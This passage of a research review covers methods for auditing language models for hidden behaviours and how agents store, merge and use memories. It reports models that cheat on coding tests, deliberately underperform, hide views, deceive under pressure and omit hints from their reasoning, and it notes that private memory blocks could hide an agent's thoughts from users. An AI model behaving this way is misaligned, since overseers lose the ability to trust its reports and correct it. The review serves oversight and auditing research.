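In the second, third and fourth rows, another language model wrote many different openings. When the investigator had to write its own, these methods did no better than ordinary chat. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which need access to activations, gave little benefit with any type of model. Sparse autoencoders also have to be trained on the model in question.

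The averages don't show every case where a method was useful. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one version that had learned this from documents, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder added. The autoencoder's features related to regulation prompted the investigator to ask about it. But having the model finish prewritten replies revealed the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs.

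The low scores are also partly due to the investigator. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have done better with the same readings. The logit lens and autoencoder readings came from 50 general prompts, so they may have missed behaviours that appear only in certain contexts.

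Questioning also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

### Planted secrets and empty searches

Finding a planted secret is weaker evidence that inspection can find content that arises in ordinary training, because a short period of training on one subject can change the activations in unusually clear ways. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models almost entirely on examples related to the secret, and inspection worked unrealistically well on the secret word. They then added ten times as many unrelated examples to prevent this. A secret that develops over long and varied training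 might be spread over many more features.

Planted secrets are also easier to find because the investigator knows they exist and often knows what kind of thing they are, and because many of them fit in a word or a sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues studied a somewhat more natural case, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks through trial and error. When they gave it an ordinary programming request, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". But the J-lens already showed many of these words in an earlier version of the model, which had read documents describing ways to cheat but had not yet practised any of them. The result therefore doesn't show that the J-lens would detect cheating that a model had discovered without such documents.

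An empty search is hard to interpret too. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds 58 per cent of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance only falls to about 30 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.42) / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 0.30

The average success rate for the hardest group of models in the 56-model comparison was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, an empty search would lower the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour only to about 44 per cent. If behaviours from ordinary training are harder to find than planted ones, an empty search is even weaker evidence that a model has none.

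A search can also miss content that is inactive on the chosen prompts, as the secret word was during a refusal, or that has no single-word name. The model may also use content without involving the J-space, as it did with the length of a line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a harmful behaviour could become as automatic as the model's use of line length with enough practice, and they don't claim that the J-lens is enough to monitor a model.

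### Reasoning in vectors

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which an observer can read. Some experimental models do this reasoning in vectors instead. At each step, the model feeds its final-layer activations back in as its next input, without choosing a word. After a fixed number of steps, it returns to ordinary text and gives its answer. In a model called Coconut, training gradually replaces written steps with vectors. Another, CODI, learns to compress written explanations into vectors.

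In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a linear map could turn these vectors into close approximations of a model's activations after each written step. Earlier studies of Coconut found that the vectors represented several possible next points on a route at once, as if the model were exploring them in parallel. Studies of CODI found intermediate results of arithmetic in the vectors.

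Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether these patterns come from reasoning in vectors. They trained a version of Coconut that received fixed, learned tokens instead of having its own activations fed back. This version appeared to explore routes in the same way. On arithmetic, its states matched the correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's. The patterns are therefore real, but they don't show that feeding vectors back produces them.

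The researchers then removed all the thinking steps and measured how often each model was right. The graph puzzles require following a chain of connections.

| | Graph puzzles | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens, nothing fed back | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

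Without its vectors, Coconut lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic but little on the graph puzzles, even though it had seemed to explore several routes on those puzzles. The model in the last row was more accurate on arithmetic without its vectors.

Since a model might have another way to reach the answer, Aswal and colleagues also ran each model on a different problem and patched in the vectors from the original problem. On the graph puzzles, this restored none of the original output. On arithmetic, patching in all the vectors together restored more of the original output than patching in the prompt did, for both Coconut models and CODI. In the model with mixed training stages, the vectors clearly affected the answers, even though the model was more accurate without them.

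Aswal and colleagues also found that the influence is often concentrated in a few directions within each vector. They report that Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, intervened on one step at a time and found that the effects varied from step to step and did not simply pass from each step to the next.

Deleting vectors had smaller effects in Chang and colleagues' own experiments, where deleting all of them changed 10.7 per cent of answers. Small edits to an early vector changed up to 24.1 per cent, but they chose the direction of the most effective edit by calculating what would make the correct answer more likely. The result shows that the vector can affect the answer, but is weaker evidence about whether the model normally stores a reasoning step there.

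Chang and colleagues also moved whole sequences of vectors from one problem to another. If a sequence holds a plan for reaching an answer, the model should tend to give the first problem's answer to the second. Only 2.5 per cent of answers changed, compared with 95 per cent when they moved written reasoning instead. They still describe the result as a transfer of plans, because the model shifted towards the first problem's answer in 48.3 per cent of cases, which is about what one would expect if the shift were equally likely to go towards or away from that answer.

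## Language-model agents that keep their memory as text

Many language-model agents keep memories as ordinary sentences in an external store, so people can read them without a probe. It is harder to find out whether the stored text is complete, whether it reached the model, and whether the model used it.

### One fact through the cycle

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how an agent maintains its store with an update rule:

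M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t), a(t), o(t), r(t))

Here M(t) is the store at step t, x(t) is the input, a(t) is the agent's action, o(t) is the environment's response, and r(t) is any reward. The rule U can add, summarise and delete entries, remove duplicates, and resolve contradictions. Because the agent's actions affect what it stores, and what it stores affects its later actions, one bad entry can cause problems for many steps.

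*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of agent memory into three stages: writing, managing and reading. The paper mainly studies mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, in its form before version 2.0.

1. Write: the language model receives the conversation and an instruction to extract facts about the user. It produces the sentence "User owns a Volvo."
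2. Manage: the code looks for the five stored memories closest in meaning to the new one. For each of them, the model compares the old fact with the new one and answers ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. If the store is empty, the code adds the fact without asking the model.
3. Read: weeks later, the user asks what to check before a long drive. The code finds the five memories closest to the question and puts them in the prompt. The model finds the Volvo there and answers.

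If the user later mentions selling the car, the model should choose UPDATE, which replaces the old sentence with "User sold their Volvo". The store then contains no sign that it once listed the user as an owner.

A-MEM, the other system in the study, would turn the same message into a note with keywords, a one-sentence context and tags. A second call to the model can then strengthen the note's links to related notes and rewrite those notes' contexts and tags. If the user takes up cycling, the Volvo note's context might change even though nothing about the car has changed.

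### The case for readable memories

DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that people should be able to read what agents remember. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they will have to rely partly on its records. They also need an accurate history of what it did before they can explain why it did it.

DeChant adds that users should be able to add and delete memories, that the memories should be separable from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. If an agent could edit its memories and earned rewards for results it reports from them, it might find it easier to change the memories than to improve the results. Mem0 and A-MEM conflict with this last principle because both let the model rewrite old entries.

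Memory also brings risks. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally in a simulation. The model deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad.

He also doubts that agents can keep all their memories in a form people can read directly. Raw records such as video may be too large to store and too hard to search, so agents will probably compress them. People would then depend on summaries or on querying the compressed memory. Either works only if the result is accurate and includes what the person is looking for. For example, a summary that lists only known types of dangerous action will leave out a danger nobody anticipated.

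### Looking inside the model at each stage

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in any stage, and the output of every stage can look normal. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had to compare a stored fact about a user's car with a new fact, that the user likes hiking. It chose UPDATE, which replaced the stored fact with the new one. The 8-billion-parameter version chose NONE, which left the stored fact unchanged. The software reported no error for the smaller model because UPDATE is a valid answer.

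Mao and colleagues used transcoders to study what the models compute at each stage. A transcoder splits the calculation of a feed-forward layer into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder splits activations. For each stage, they identified the ten features that most consistently contributed to the model's next word. They set these features to zero on new prompts and measured how much the probability of that word changed, then did the same with random features from the same layers. The table shows the difference between the two effects, on a scale from 0 to 1.

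| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3, 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest Qwen-3 model, only the Manage figure is clearly above zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can choose a memory operation before they can reliably extract or use the facts involved, which would explain the hiking mistake. However, this order depends on the memory system. With A-MEM, where the Write stage produces keywords in a fixed format, the Write features already had a sizeable effect at 0.6 billion parameters.

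Despite the near-zero figures, the smallest model recalled 54 per cent of the facts and answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly in the full mem0 system, so it must have been processing the content somehow.

The method may have missed this because the researchers froze attention, which is how strongly each word draws on earlier words, and looked for features only in the feed-forward layers. If a small model finds the right word to copy mainly through attention, removing those features will have little effect. Mao and colleagues therefore claim "no detectable signal" only for the part of the network they traced. They also traced only prompts that the models handled correctly. The prompts supplied the start of each answer, so the Write figures cover only the word that follows "User", usually a verb.

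When the researchers removed 100 features instead of ten, the Write figure for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.224 to 0.358. This model probably distributes the computation over more features, so the lower figures for the larger models don't mean that their circuits are weaker.

In the models with at least 4 billion parameters, Write and Read shared a group of features near the end of the network, which Mao and colleagues call a hub. To find out what the hub carries, they copied the values of ten hub features from one Read prompt into an unrelated one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this changed the top prediction in 110 of 200 cases, while copying other features from the same layers changed none.

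If the hub held the remembered fact, the model should have switched to the other prompt's answer, as in the Eiffel Tower patching experiment, but it never did. Although the hub clearly affects the answer, the test provides no evidence that it stores the fact. Mao and colleagues suggest that it carries a more general state that helps the model base its answer on the supplied text. The same transplant changed none of the 200 predictions in the 4-billion-parameter model and ten in the 14-billion-parameter one.

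### Finding the stage that failed

Mao and colleagues also used the features to identify which stage of memory had failed. They took 193 wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and reconstructed the final Read prompt for each. They then removed the features associated with each stage in turn, and attributed the error to the stage whose features affected the answer most.

This method identified the right stage 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent for a language model that read the whole record of what the system had done and 67.4 per cent for a probe trained on labelled failures. The lead over the language model is about six cases. The correct stage is also somewhat uncertain, because the labels came partly from a language model that agreed with people 79 to 84 per cent of the time.

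Someone who knows the correct answer can often find the fault just by reading the records. If the Volvo is missing from the extracted facts, the Write stage failed. If it reached the store and then disappeared, the Manage stage failed. If it is still in the store, they next check whether the search returned it.

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) traced every miss in this way. A user mentioned five requirements for a trip, such as a vegetarian diet, and later asked the agent to list them. The agent could see only the last four messages, which no longer included the requirements. In some runs, it could save notes to a store and search them. Four GPT-5 models attempted the task five times each. With the store, they recalled 82 of the 100 requirements. Without it, they recalled none by default, but all of them when told to repeat every requirement in each reply.

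The store kept all 244 notes, so none of the 18 misses came from lost data. (In earlier runs, before the researchers fixed a bug, the store lost 47 per cent of the notes.) The agents often saved the same requirement several times in different words. They searched the store only once per run, and the search returned at most eight notes. Duplicates took up some of those places, so some requirements never reached the model. In every run, the agent listed exactly the requirements that were in the notes it received.

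Khan and Lipizzi attribute the misses to the agents' reading policy. But Khan and Lipizzi partly set that policy themselves by telling the agents to search when the user asked about earlier information, and the limit of eight came from the tool.

They predicted that keeping duplicates out of the store would solve the problem, and tested this by adding code that dropped any new note too similar to an old one. Eighteen of 20 new runs were perfect. The code returned "saved" even when it dropped a note, so the conversations contained 109 reports of saves that never happened. Someone who read only the conversations would have been wrong about what was in the store.

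### A companion whose memories never merged

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, found a failure that even someone reading the memory store could easily miss. They built Lita, a companion agent that chatted with nine of their colleagues for about a month. Lita stored facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and first-person notes about how it was changing. When a new observation or note resembled an old one, the code was supposed to merge the two and raise the entry's confidence.

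This never happened for the observations or the notes. The code merged two entries only if they shared at least three words, and it identified words by splitting the text at spaces. The entries were in Japanese, which is normally written without spaces between words, so the code treated each entry as one long word. All 586 entries kept their starting confidence of 0.3. The researchers discovered the problem only in an audit months later.

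Each prompt to Lita's model was supposed to include the eight best-established notes about Lita, but because all the notes had the same confidence, it included the eight oldest surviving notes. The store of habits had limited space and discarded 73.6 per cent of its observations, losing the most about the people who talked to Lita most. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative user and 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

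Users could ask Lita to list its current memories, but the list didn't show which entries Lita had discarded or whether it had merged any. Users rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale. Only one of the nine users agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations. Ikeda and Ishikawa allow that Lita may have changed by some other route. They recommend that developers report how many entries a system has written, merged and kept. One small deployment can't show how common such failures are.

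### A secret that is not stored anywhere

An agent can also talk about a memory that doesn't exist. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) had language models choose a secret word for a player to guess letter by letter. A model may pick a word in its hidden reasoning, but chat systems usually discard that reasoning before the next turn, leaving no record of the word.

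Suppose the player has uncovered C A _ and now guesses T. The agent must reveal the T if the word is CAT, but say there isn't one if the word is CAR. The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so an agent that relies only on the conversation will respond the same way, or with the same probabilities, and can't be reliably right in both. Baldelli and colleagues use this argument to prove that no such agent can guarantee that it will both keep its word secret and never change it.

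The proof assumes that the same conversation could occur with either secret word. It wouldn't apply to an agent that always chose CAT, because that agent could arrive at the same word afresh on every turn. The agent would get the word from its weights and wouldn't need any other memory.

The models in the experiments rarely managed anything like this. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the clues and included the revealed word. The agent passed if it confirmed only the revealed word.

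Across four models, agents with only the conversation passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games. Agents with mem0 added passed in 2 to 8 per cent, and those with A-MEM passed in 2 to 6 per cent. Both systems collect information from the conversation, which never contained the secret. Agents with a private block of text that they rewrote every turn passed in 76 to 100 per cent of games. The private text was less reliable when the secret was a medical diagnosis, with one model passing only 18 per cent of the time.

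Asking an agent for its secret word is a poor way to find out whether it has one, because it may make up the word when asked. If the agent keeps the word in a private text block, anyone with access to the block can check. Baldelli and colleagues warn that, unless someone monitors it, such a block also gives an agent somewhere to keep thoughts that users can't see.

### Changing what the agent remembers

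Even a memory that reaches the model may not affect what it does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering the memories of four agent systems. Some memories were raw, step-by-step records of earlier attempts. Others were condensed lessons, such as advice to look up a person's exact name when search results conflict. The researchers emptied the memories but kept their headings, shuffled the steps of raw records, swapped in unrelated material, or replaced the lessons with strings of symbols.

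Altering the raw records usually made the agents much less successful, but altering the lessons mostly made little difference. One system, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons, so its agents had no raw records to rely on instead. They did worse when the researchers removed the lessons, but hardly worse when the researchers replaced them with meaningless symbols. The agents may have benefited from having text in that position, whatever it contained. The natural assumption on reading ReasoningBank's store, that the agents were applying its advice, may therefore be wrong.

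The results don't prove that agents ignore lessons. The comparisons are mostly of success rates, and an agent could follow an altered lesson and still succeed. Some lessons may also describe what the model would have done anyway. In some cases, agents succeeded without the lessons and failed with them, often because the lessons distracted them from the task, so the text probably sometimes influences them.

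Memories of either kind mattered little when the model could do the task without them. On two sets of 100 knowledge questions, an agent with intact memories scored 62 on the first and 48 on the second. With altered memories, it scored 63 to 65 on the first and 43 to 47 on the second.

Agents can also follow raw records too closely. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents the same starting records and varied which new ones they could add. They found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes. If the agent then stored its flawed output, it could repeat the mistake in later tasks.

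| New records added | Medical-records agent | Driving agent | Network-security agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. The first two agents succeeded less often when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, although storing everything gave them far more experience to draw on. The strictest filter worked best, but it used known correct answers as a stand-in for human checking, which may not be available for every task.

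### Written reasoning as a short-term memory

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text works as a short-term memory, because the model can store an intermediate result in it and use that result several steps later. Chang and colleagues changed nearly all answers by moving written reasoning from one problem to another, which suggests that models rely on this text.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a way to test a single step. The experimenter replaces step k with one that contradicts it, and the agent then redoes everything that follows:

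a\* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, s\*ₙ)

Here q is the question, s′ₖ is the altered step, s\*ₙ is the last new step, and a\* is the new answer. Suppose an agent writes "12 boxes of 6 make 72" and then subtracts 2 to get 70. The experimenter changes 72 to 82. If the answer becomes 80, the agent used the altered step. If the answer is still 70, the agent may have ignored the step or noticed the mistake and corrected it. The experimenter has to read the new steps to tell which.

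The reasoning a model relies on can still leave out something important. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

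Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones. In general, written reasoning is informative enough to be worth monitoring, but an observer can't assume it includes everything that influenced the answer.

### What a log can and cannot show

A memory store's current contents can't show what an agent had available when it acted, because the entries may have changed since then. A log can show this if it records four things about each memory. The table applies these four things to the Volvo.

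| The log records | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Whether the memory existed when the agent acted | The agent stored the fact on 3 March and answered on 20 March |
| Source | Where the information came from | A message from the user, and not a web page or the model's own guess |
| Versions | What the memory said at that moment | "Owns a Volvo" until 12 May, then "sold their Volvo" |
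| Retrieval record | Whether the memory reached the model | The search terms, the five memories returned, and the full prompt |

Log entries should come from the code that changes the store. Entries taken from the agent's conversation may include saves that never happened, as in Khan and Lipizzi's experiment. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log, for the reason DeChant gives. Ikeda and Ishikawa add in their audit that a log should record merges and deletions as well as additions, so that someone can notice when one of these processes never runs.

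Even a complete log of this kind shows only what the model received and what it produced. If the Volvo was in the prompt and the answer mentions checking the tyres, the model may have used the memory or given the advice it would give any driver. The log also leaves out anything the model inferred without writing it down, as in the hint experiment.

If a log includes the full prompt and the exact version of the model, an experimenter can test whether a memory affected the answer. They can delete the memory from the prompt, such as a note about a Volvo, or change the Volvo to a motorcycle, and run the model again. Answers vary from run to run, so each version of the prompt needs several runs. If the answers don't change after a deletion, the model may not have used the memory, or it may have used the same fact from elsewhere in the prompt, such as a duplicate note.
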